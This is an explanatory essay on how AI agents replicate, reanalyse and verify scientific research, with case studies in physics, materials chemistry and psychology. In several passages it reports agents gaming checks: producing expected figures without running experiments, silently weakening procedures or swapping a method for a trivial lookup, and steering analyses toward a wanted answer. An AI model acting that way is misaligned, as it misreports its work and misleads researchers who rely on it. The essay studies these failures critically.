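The other agents sometimes produced the right figure without doing the experiment. One figure, from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills in Minecraft, showed the results of a test of whether those skills helped with new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved the tasks, whereas Faraday's agent learned the skills before using them. A checker that looked only at the figure could have accepted either attempt.

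The scores depend heavily on the AI judge, a version of GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of human experts on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.66 between two runs of the judge, 0.30 between two experts, and only 0.19 between the judge and the experts. These cases were deliberately difficult, chosen because this judge and a simpler one disagreed about them, but they still show that a judge can be consistent without being right. Experts did prefer Faraday in 29 of 41 comparisons, though the judge had given it a clear lead in all 41.

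Replica measures how good the agent is, not whether the paper is right. An agent's figure could differ from the original because the finding is false, the agent is weak or the experiment was too small. The benchmark doesn't include papers known to be wrong, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can detect a wrong paper.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined such failures more closely. Their system, ABE-Ralph, writes down what a faithful repeat must include, guides an agent through the work and then audits the code, numbers and reasoning. In 30 attempts to repeat machine-learning studies, 93% of the programs ran, but only 13 attempts (43%) passed the audit. A single attempt could have several faults:

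| Fault | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Stopped before completing the required experiments | 16 |
| Weakened the procedure without reporting it | 6 |
| Replaced the central method with something trivial | 5 |
| Ran on so small a scale that the conclusion reversed | 4 |
| Gave correct numbers under the wrong labels | 2 |

These faults can make an attempt seem to confirm or refute a claim it hasn't tested. In one attempt, the text-generating part of a system failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up exact matches. The numbers came out as expected, so the attempt seemed to confirm a method the agent had never run. Other attempts tested U-Net, a network for analysing images, on so little data that simpler networks beat it. A reader could have taken this to refute the original claim, which was about larger experiments.

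Comparing the final numbers with the paper did little to prevent these problems. When Yu and colleagues switched off that part of the audit, the average quality score fell by only 0.7 points out of 100, compared with 5.5 points when they switched off the check of whether the experiment followed the paper's logic.

### Testing social-science claims on new data

In the social sciences, an agent also has to find new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims that human teams had already tested on new data for the SCORE programme. The teams confirmed 20 and failed to confirm 19, so the benchmark can test whether an agent recognizes a claim that doesn't replicate.

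An agent using GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of 39 claims (77%). Always answering "confirmed" would have matched the team on 20. However, the agent used the new data the human team had collected, and usually the team's code too. It did worse when it had to write the code itself.

Finding the data was much harder. Suitable data were available online for 19 of the claims. The GPT-5 agent found at least one required source for 12 of these, but every required source for only three. The benchmark may have undercounted its successes, since it accepted only the sources that the human teams had used. Most of the claims outside these 19 came from experiments, which need new participants to repeat.

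The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But the result suggests that agents will first make replication cheap where governments or researchers already publish comparable data, such as surveys that repeat the same questions every few years.

### Analysing the old data again

An agent can also ignore the original analysis and design its own analysis of the same data. This can expose a result that depends on choices made in the original analysis, but it can't correct for luck in who took part. If the patients who received reminders happened to be unusually keen on vaccination, that imbalance will be in the data every analyst uses.

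*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* tried this on 180 published studies. Claude Opus 4.7 received a claim, the paper and the data, wrote its own analysis, and did so five times for each study. For 82 studies, the results could be compared with reanalyses by people:

| Result of the reanalysis | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
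| Effect within 0.05 of the original | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 of the original | 65% | 66% |

Across all the studies for which Claude produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% and came within 0.05 Cohen's *d* units of the original effect in 24%. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so Claude used data from a later replication, which made agreement less likely.

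Claude's higher agreement with the original papers may come from following them more closely rather than from better analysis. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the average human reanalysis. Yet removing the methods section or supplying only the abstract made almost no difference. In both cases, Claude's input still included the claimed effect and its direction. A test found no clear sign that memorized results explained the agreement, although many of the papers may have been in the model's training data. A stricter test would withhold the direction of the claim, for example by asking only whether reminders affect vaccination.

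### What many parallel analyses reveal

The pattern of disagreement among analysts can show which choice matters. One of the six hypotheses in Gao and Xiao's experiment concerned changes in trading volume. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, nearly all of it because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. A reader of any single report would probably not have realized how much the estimate depended on this choice.

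The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study it imitated took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

Running 150 agents is an inefficient way to find such choices, because most agents make the same ones. Gao and Xiao therefore divided the work among agents with separate roles. One agent lists the reasonable choices for a published study, and a second rejects invalid ones before any agent has calculated a result. A third runs every combination of the remaining choices, and a fourth reviews the code. The process costs tens of dollars per paper.

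Applying it to ten studies from a management journal produced 1,755 estimates. The published direction of the effect mostly held, but statistical significance often disappeared. In two of the ten papers, no valid combination gave a main result that was both significant and in the published direction. Five papers included claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

A claim can still be true if its result loses statistical significance, since some valid methods are less precise than others. The verdicts also depend on which choices an AI system judged valid. In three papers, it had rejected the choice behind the headline result. Gao and Xiao keep the papers anonymous to protect the authors' reputations, so outsiders can't check whether those authors had a good reason for that choice.

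Any list of choices can also be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), an earlier project found that about a third of its AI analysts' decisions did not fit a list drawn up in advance, and at least one of those decisions changed a conclusion.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use the spread of results to calculate an *m-value*. Unlike a p-value, it measures how unusual the published result is among the results that someone could have reported. AI agents run many acceptable analyses of the same data, and the m-value is twice the share whose results are at least as extreme as the published one, in the same direction. If 20 of 1,000 analyses of the reminder study gave an effect of six points or more, the m-value of the six-point result would be 0.04.

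Miao and colleagues tested the idea on a project in which 42 teams of researchers had analysed whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. If the researchers' analyses had been typical of these, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact 13.5% did, and among statistically significant results the figure was 40%. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting.

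Alternatively, some human results may look extreme because the agents tried too few methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do. Repeating the exercise with a different company's model gave nearly the same m-values, but this is reassuring only if the two models don't share the same tendencies. An unusual analysis can also be the correct one, so a low m-value is a reason to ask the authors about their choices, not to reject their result.

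### Searching for a wanted answer

Being able to run thousands of analyses also helps someone who has already decided what to find. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for welfare and whether coffee is good for health. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't tell any of them to look for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds, then chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

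The agents' results tended to match their beliefs. On immigration, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 72% as much as those of human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap between the agents appeared even after the team scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

The records show that the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. When an early analysis suggested that immigration reduces support, agents with anti-immigration views tended to accept it. One agent with pro-immigration views attributed the result to differences between countries and added controls for them, which is a reasonable step. The gap between the two sides grew with each round, and grew again when the agents chose which analysis to report.

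This may explain why, in the reanalysis of 180 studies, telling Claude to be supportive or sceptical changed the share of effects it recovered by only four percentage points. But Claude had to settle on one reasonable analysis, so it had less opportunity to search.

Reviewers could not reliably identify the slanted analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and human experts examined 40 and accepted 31 by majority. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as they would in a published paper. Each analysis was usually defensible on its own, and the bias came from choosing among 100 analyses.

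Reviewers with the full record can do somewhat better. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 analyses of three datasets by AI agents, whose instructions ranged from doubting a hypothesis to actively seeking support for it. An AI auditor read the complete transcripts and rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek support, and a little over a fifth of the others.

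The audit reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the sceptical ones. Instructions still shifted the results among analyses that passed the audit. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data, and to report the whole range of results.

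Even with a log, researchers could still have searched privately for an analysis that gives a six-point effect. But a journal that has the data can pay for its own set of analyses, run by agents that haven't been shown the paper's result, to see whether six points is typical or rare.

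## Which fields these checks can cover

AI removes almost all the work from some checks but little from others, so its effect on the reliability of research will differ a lot between fields. For example, a journal could commission a thousand analyses of the vaccine reminder data this week, but nobody can test the reminders on new patients until the next flu season.

### A ranking of checks

Ding and colleagues rank the checks that AI research systems use by two criteria. A check is *sound* if only true claims can pass it. It is *resistant to gaming* if a system can't pass it without doing what it claims to have done.

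| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof assistant accepts a proof | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Tests that run the code | Coding agents |
| 3 | A physical experiment or a simulator | Robot laboratories |
| 4 | Sources that support a statement | Literature reviews |
| 5 | A substitute score, often from a trained model | Systems that improve their own benchmark results |
| 6 | A human expert's judgment | People working with AI |
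| 7 | Agreement between AI agents, or logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | A model's opinion of its own work | AI judges |

A proof assistant is the most reliable check because an accepted proof establishes its formal statement, however persuasive or deceptive the author is, although the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that there are exceptions. A model's own opinion is the least reliable because AI judges agree only roughly with people and tend to favour long answers and their own work.

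Many AI research systems rely on the weaker checks. Of the 26 works whose evaluation methods Ding and colleagues recorded, 17 used human experts, 16 used an AI reviewer, and only two tested their results in a laboratory or in real use. The sample is mostly computing research, which rarely needs a laboratory, but an AI reviewer is a weak check there too.

### Where the ranking misleads

The top and bottom of the ranking are convincing, but the middle is disputable. Ding and colleagues treat the two criteria as rising together, but the criteria don't always do so. Randomized trials by independent teams are very hard to game, yet at the usual threshold they will show an effect for about one in twenty treatments that have none.

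Tier 3 includes both experiments and simulators. An experiment is the better check of a claim about nature, because an AI agent can find and exploit faults in a simulator, and nature has no such faults. Experiments arguably belong above tier 2 as well. Rerunning the script for the reminder study is a tier 2 check and a trial with new patients is a tier 3 check, but only the trial tests whether reminders work. The trial ranks lower because the tiers are ordered by how definite a check's result is, not by how much of the claim it tests.

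Ding and colleagues also place some checks differently in their detailed tables than in their text. Medicine is in tier 3 in the tables because clinical evidence is the best check it has, but AI systems that predict the results of clinical trials are near the bottom in the text because nobody has run those trials yet. AI models trained to grade other models are in tier 2 in the tables but tier 5 in the text. Models that predict protein structures are in tier 3 in the tables but near the bottom in the text.

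A high confidence score from a protein model means that similar predictions were often right. But a wrong prediction can score just as high when the protein is unlike any in the model's training data.

Their most useful advice is to rank each claim separately instead of giving a whole system one grade. An AI system that controls telescopes may decide that a flash of light deserves a second look, and follow-up observations will soon show whether it was right. Its explanation of what caused the flash may get no such test. Readers who trust the system because of its good decisions may wrongly trust its explanations too.

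### Eight fields compared

Fields differ in what people can prove, what they can rerun, what they can repeat cheaply and what stays slow:

| Field | Prove | Rerun | Repeat cheaply | Stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Theorems with a formal statement | Proof checks and computer searches | Proofs by another route | Agreeing on new definitions |
| Software | That code meets a specification | Existing tests | Tests on new inputs | Learning whether the specification suits real use |
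| Theoretical physics | What follows from a model | Calculations and simulations | Calculations by another method | Comparing the model with nature |
| Machine learning | Some properties of algorithms | Training and test code | Small experiments | The largest training runs |
| Economics and other work on existing data | Properties of statistical methods | The whole analysis | New analyses of the same data | Collecting new data and establishing causes |
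| Chemistry and materials | Little about real samples | Analysis of measurements | Reactions that a robot can run | Identifying unfamiliar products |
| Biology and medicine | Little about living things | Analysis of measurements | Automated tests on cells and enzymes | Clinical trials |
| Sciences of unrepeatable events | Little about what happened | Analyses and simulations | New analyses of surviving evidence | Waiting for comparable events |

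### Mathematics and software

Machine checking covers more of mathematics than of any other field, and its coverage is growing quickly. Kevin Buzzard, quoted on the link blog skybrian, recalls that formalizing global class field theory, a large area of number theory, "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI's complete formal proof of the unit-distance result again changed his view of what was possible.

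Some results come with a *certificate*, extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that certificates also exist for some optimization problems and equations. As with a formal proof, the check doesn't depend on how an AI system found the answer.

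A software test shows how a program behaves on one input, while a formal proof can cover every input that a specification allows. The specification then becomes the weak point. Cook once looked into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme and found that the formally verified software made unrealistic assumptions. It guaranteed safety for objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude, which would hardly need the software. A proof cannot establish how real drones move, because that requires flight data.

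### A false theorem in particle physics

Theoretical physicists often work out what a theory implies before anyone knows whether it describes nature. Proof assistants can check that reasoning.

The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs field, which helps give other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model is a popular extension that adds a second. Its *potential* is a formula that gives an energy for every combination of values of the two fields. The potential is *stable* if the energy never falls below some fixed value.

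In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a condition for the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential, and it became a standard reference. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath set out to add it to Physlib, a library of physics written in Lean. This was meant to be a routine exercise with a paper that seemed unlikely to contain an error, but the formalization showed that the condition does not guarantee stability (Tooby-Smith 2026, *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*).

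The mistake is easier to see with the potential in this form:

V = r J₂(**k**) + r² J₄(**k**)

Here r is a positive number that measures the size of the fields, and **k** is a set of three numbers that works roughly like a direction. J₂ and J₄ depend only on **k**. When r is large, the r² term dominates, so a positive J₄ pushes the energy up. The 2006 condition required that in every direction either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

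This gives the energy a lower bound in each direction, but stability requires a single lower bound for all directions, and the separate bounds can get lower without limit. In a direction where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy is −J₂²/(4J₄), which is far below zero if J₄ is tiny compared with J₂².

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only in the direction where k₁ = 1, and J₂ is zero there too, so the condition holds. In nearby directions, J₄ shrinks much faster than J₂. Where k₂ is negative, the lowest energy is about −33 at 10 degrees from that direction, −3,300 at 1 degree and −330,000 at a tenth of a degree. Someone who tested directions one at a time would find a lowest energy in each, even though there is none overall.

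Lean accepted a proof that this potential satisfies the 2006 condition but is unstable. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected condition, which requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single constant c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative.

The error probably did little damage. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists study only the r² part, for which the paper's conclusions still hold. The paper's authors have acknowledged the error and plan a correction, according to *The Audit Era of Science Begins*, a post on elmerdata.ai that its author drafted with AI help.

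Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. The paper was one of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalize, so there may be many more such errors, though one case is not enough to estimate how many. People wrote and checked the formal statements with little help from AI. AI could make such audits much faster, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statements describe the intended physics.

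The proof settles a question about the model, and the answer would be the same whether or not nature has a second Higgs doublet. The proof assumes the formula for the potential, so Lean can't test whether that formula describes real particles. Physicists would need evidence from a machine such as the Large Hadron Collider for that. Tomašev and colleagues note that such facilities take years to build, are expensive to run and are in demand from many researchers. Even if an AI system produced a hundred consistent theories in a day, it would have to wait for access to these facilities to test them.

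### Machine learning and existing data

Small machine-learning experiments take little compute to repeat, but checking claims about the largest models may require training another model of that size. Ding and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score only the final result. An agent that accidentally trains on the test answers can get the same score as one with a better method. A new test set would reveal the difference, but someone would have to collect the examples.

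In economics and other fields that use existing data, a new analysis can't remove a bias already in the data. For example, a clinic may have sent vaccination reminders only to patients who had given it a phone number, and those patients may already have been keener on vaccination. AI agents could adjust for age, income and past visits in thousands of ways without finding out how keen each patient was.

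Tomašev and colleagues point out that records of the past show which things went together, but that learning what causes what takes either extra assumptions or an experiment. They still recommend using existing data to decide which experiments are worth running. Sometimes something close to an experiment happens on its own, for example when a clinic starts sending reminders on a fixed date, but researchers can't arrange one when they need it.

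### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

A chemist who claims to have made a new material has to show what the sample contains, usually with powder X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit doesn't prove that the model is correct, because different crystals can produce almost identical patterns.

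The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates the whole process of making and testing new materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product. Its software chooses the recipes, interprets the measurements and changes the recipe if an attempt fails. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in November 2023, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

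Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on X. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then contacted him and suggested a fuller study. Their team published it in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

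The critics worked from the graphs in the A-Lab paper's supplement. Their software couldn't trace the dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the data by adding each plotted fit to its plotted error. They then repeated the refinements with the program the A-Lab had used. They admit that the reconstructed data are worse than the originals and that others could improve on their fits.

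The A-Lab team had classed 36 products as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with the analysis of 35 of them, and several problems with some:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
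| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Earlier researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns *disorder*. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, contains three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, and these were predicted to form a regular pattern. Chemists already knew a family of materials in which magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random. The regular pattern would produce extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurement lacks them.

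The spacing of the atoms also suggests that the sample is the known material. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected for a random mixture that is one quarter nickel.

For some targets, X-ray diffraction could hardly have shown whether the predicted compound had been made. Five of these were related to the pigment Naples yellow. In one of them, tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the predicted ordered compound and the known disordered one have almost the same diffraction pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that nobody should claim a new material when a known one explains the data equally well.

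The robots worked reliably. The corrected A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports an average exception rate of about 3.9% over 2,455 samples, mostly because of mechanical problems such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The interpretation of the results was much weaker. The developers of the automated refinement program had trained it on eight measurements of one compound and tested it on three mixtures of two others. Training rewarded the program for improving the fit, but not for checking whether a known material would fit equally well.

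The A-Lab case is also a reason not to rank human experts below substitute scores. The lab performed real experiments, but its software measured success partly by a substitute score, and human experts found the mistakes. Experts are slower and less consistent than a program, but they may notice that it is testing the wrong thing.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he provided new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. That evidence could rule out some misidentifications, but it didn't answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements. Ceder agreed that a person could do a better refinement, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

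Helix (2026) reports that the formal correction came in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the measurements by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The reanalysis confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The team removed one more compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, and its title no longer contains the word "novel".

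The claim that the A-Lab had discovered 41 materials new to science has not held up, but the two sides still differ on how many identifications were right. They may partly be counting different things, since the corrected supplement still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a success while also citing a 1992 study of the disordered material. A robot that makes the right mixture of elements is useful even if the atoms are not arranged as predicted.

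Outsiders could find the errors because the team had published its graphs and structure files. The correction was still slow compared with the experiments, which took 17 days. The critics published their study after about three months, and the corrected paper appeared more than two years after the original.

### Biology and medicine

Robots are well suited to some biological experiments. The robot scientists Adam and Eve ran large numbers of yeast-growth experiments and drug tests, and a laboratory could repeat many such experiments within days. It is harder to find out whether a result from cells also holds in patients.

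Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, including the cost of having capital tied up for years. They also cite a 2012 finding that the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug doubles roughly every nine years. Clinical trials are a major cause of the increase, because recruiting and monitoring patients has become more expensive. New drugs also have to improve on a growing number of existing ones. Even if an AI system suggests a promising molecule in an hour, testing it may still take a decade.

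Volunteers are scarce too, and trouble recruiting or keeping them often delays trials or ends them early. More personalised medicine could make this worse. Suppose 20,000 people have a disease and 5%, or 1,000, would join a trial. If an AI system designs a treatment for a genetic subtype that affects one patient in ten, only 100 of those volunteers would have that subtype. If the treatment works very well, 100 people may be enough to show that, but probably not to detect a rare side effect.

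Ethics also limits repetition. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only while experts are unsure which is better. A convincing first trial may end that uncertainty, and it would then be hard to justify giving half the patients in a second trial the treatment that did worse.

Without a trial, a reader can check only the reasoning behind a medical claim. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that links its diagnosis to a visible mark on a chest X-ray. A doctor can confirm that the mark is there, but the diagnosis may still be wrong.

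Faster computers do not speed up biological processes. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, and researchers testing whether a new crop resists drought have to wait for one or more growing seasons in different climates.

### Events that happen only once

Researchers can't rerun a financial crisis, the settlement of the Americas or the formation of a galaxy, but they can re-examine the evidence that such events leave behind. The team that disputed the age of the Monte Verde camp, for example, returned to the site and dated it again.

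AI can help most in fields where comparable events keep happening. A weather model makes forecasts that people can check the next day, so its developers soon learn how accurate it is. Nobody can check a climate model's projection for 2100 against the actual climate in time for the result to be useful. Researchers can compare the model with past climates and with other models, but those models may share its errors.

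Some experiments would be possible but unwise. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a large-scale climate intervention. Researchers would have no untreated planet for comparison, and they might be unable to reverse the effects. AI agents could simulate the intervention many times, but that wouldn't remove the doubt about whether the simulation is right.

### Can robot laboratories and simulators widen the coverage?

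An optimist can reply that checks that are slow today may become faster. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and robots could similarly reduce the cost of other measurements. Tomašev and colleagues describe automated laboratories and contract research companies as services that an AI system could use much as it now uses a computer program.

Robot laboratories provide a strong check when the measurement is the goal. Ding and colleagues describe one that varied the composition of thin films to make them carry electrical charge better. If a model predicts a good film and the instrument measures a bad one, the system discards it. The instrument doesn't test the model's explanation of why some films are better, or whether the result holds outside the range of recipes tested.

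Recent projects show that this approach is spreading. The US Department of Energy's *New Approach to Materials Synthesis* (2025) reports that a robot laboratory tested new rules for choosing starting materials and got a purer product for 32 of 35 targets. In June 2026, NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* presented a system that maps how a catalyst's structure affects what it produces. Both projects compare many recipes under the same conditions, which suits robots better than deciding whether a material is new to science.

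OpenAI and the company Molecule.one combined GPT-5.4 with an automated laboratory to improve a reaction that medicinal chemists had struggled to run reliably. OpenAI called the system a "near-autonomous AI chemist". According to R&D World, the laboratory screened reactions in tiny volumes, and human chemists then repeated representative ones by hand at a larger scale. These repeats were a better check than running the robot again, because an error caused by the robot or the tiny volumes would probably not have recurred in them.

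Interpretation is improving too. Physicists at UC Davis have developed a score for how well an X-ray pattern supports the conclusion that a predicted compound is present. It needs no machine-learning training and records failed attempts, which could help robot laboratories avoid some of the A-Lab's mistakes. But no score based on X-ray patterns alone can distinguish two materials with the same pattern, so laboratories will also need other measurements.

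Simulators are getting better, but they depend on experiments. The A-Lab team compared 11,519 computed crystal structures with measured ones and found that the computed volumes were 4.32% too large on average, enough to shift the X-ray peaks. AI models trained on measured crystals reduced the average error on a separate test set from 4.02% to 1.78%. The correction may be less accurate for materials unlike any that chemists have measured, which are often the most interesting ones.

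Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to filter ideas before an experiment, not to replace it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a simulated test passes 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Then 9 working drugs and 99 others would pass. The laboratory would have 108 drugs to test instead of 1,000, but about 92% of them would still fail.

AI can also speed up parts of a clinical trial, for example by searching health records for suitable patients, and it can help companies drop weak drugs before they reach a trial. These savings could make more trials affordable, but researchers would still have to follow patients with a chronic disease for years to learn whether a treatment kept working.

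## Where judgment is still needed

Even in the fields that these checks cover best, they test only part of a study. Somebody has to choose what to prove or measure, and how, and then decide what the result means. For the vaccine reminder trial and its six-point effect, this involves at least seven decisions:

| Decision | In the reminder study |
|---|---|
| Which question matters | Whether to study reminders or, say, opening hours that keep patients away |
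| Whether the measure captures the concept | Whether vaccinations at the clinic can stand for all vaccinations |
| Whether the design tests the claim | Whether the trial shows that patients forget, or only that messages bring them in |
| Which background assumptions to accept | Whether reminded patients told relatives in the other group, which would hide part of the effect |
| What the result means | Whether one extra vaccination for every 17 messages is a success |
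| How far the result generalizes | Whether it holds in other towns or in a milder flu season |
| When the evidence is enough to act | Whether to start sending reminders now or wait for a second trial |

Once someone has raised one of these questions, a check can sometimes help answer it. For example, if patients came to the clinic instead of going to their pharmacy, pharmacy records would show it. But rerunning the clinic's analysis would never lead anyone to look at those records.

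Whether to act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 64% chance that the reminders work, as in the earlier example of a single positive study, and that if they do, they raise the vaccination rate by six percentage points. Texting 10,000 patients would bring 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.64 = 384 extra vaccinations on average, and a mistake would waste only the price of the messages. The same evidence would be a poor reason to stop phoning frail patients and text them instead.

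### Anger that came from computers

A study can pass every check and still reach an unsupported conclusion if it measures the wrong thing. In 2010 the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff analysed messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on September 11, 2001. They used LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, to track words expressing sadness, anxiety and anger through the day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Anger trumped terror on 9/11* describes the study's main finding, that anger appeared immediately after the first attack and then rose steadily.

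Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University, wanted to use the same messages to study courage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she opened them in Excel, which displays them line by line, and soon noticed one message repeated thousands of times. It was an automated request to reboot a machine, and it contained the word "critical", which is on LIWC's list of anger words. These alerts accounted for 5,974 of the 16,624 anger words (35.9%), as *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* reports, and the steady rise disappears when they are removed.

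Rerunning the original analysis would have produced the same rise. A complete log would have shown the right messages, the right word list and no mistakes in the arithmetic. If a hundred analysts had tried different time intervals but all used LIWC's list, most would probably have agreed with the original. If another team had repeated the study with messages from a hurricane that also damaged computer systems, servers would again have sent a growing number of alerts, and the team would have found another rise in "anger". The study would then have been reproducible, fully logged and replicated, but there would still have been no good evidence for its conclusion.

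The result also made sense to Pury when she first read it, she said, and she found the fault only by reading the messages. A current language model would probably recognise a reboot request as an automatic alert if it read one, but an agent told to rerun a word count has little reason to read the messages. If researchers replaced the word list with a language model's ratings of anger, they would still have to check whether those ratings measure anger.

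### Calculation and interpretation

AI scientists can be much better at calculating results than at interpreting them. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Edison Scientific that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. In an average run, the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code that produced it.

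Experts judged 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers. They tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think accuracy was low probably because the system tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. They also found that it overstates its claims and invents measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret.

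One of their examples shows how a correct calculation can lead to an overconfident conclusion. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos then concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, not making new ones. But the data contained only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and ruling out new production requires knowing how fast the chemicals form and break down.

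The links to code and papers let a reader find the basis for such a claim, but the reader still has to judge whether it is enough. A Kosmos run typically produces 75 to 100 claims, with 25 in each of three or four accounts of discoveries. Mitchener and colleagues write that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. Kosmos is now a year old, and newer systems may interpret their results better.

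### Right answers from poor reasoning

Mistaken interpretations would do less harm if agents tested them and dropped the ones that failed. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others, agents had to work out an unknown from evidence, for example by adding reagents to a simulated solution to find out which metals it contained. An agent that suspects silver should run a test that would come out differently for mercury, and change its mind if the result points to mercury.

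An AI model labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in a sample of the agents' logs. On 25 logs, its labels agreed closely with those of human experts. The agents often skipped steps that a careful scientist would take:

- In 68% of logs, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested.
- In only 26% did it revise a belief because the evidence contradicted it.
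- In only 7% did it bring several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

An agent can still reach the right answer this way, so a benchmark that scores only answers won't detect the problem. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work can't justify the knowledge they produce.

This matters little when something else justifies the result, as Lean does for a proof. Ignoring a result is also not always a mistake. Agents did so more often in the procedural tasks (82% of logs) than in the detective tasks (60%), yet they did better on the procedural ones. The detective tasks are more worrying because agents didn't succeed at them reliably. In two areas of chemistry, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in every one of four to six attempts.

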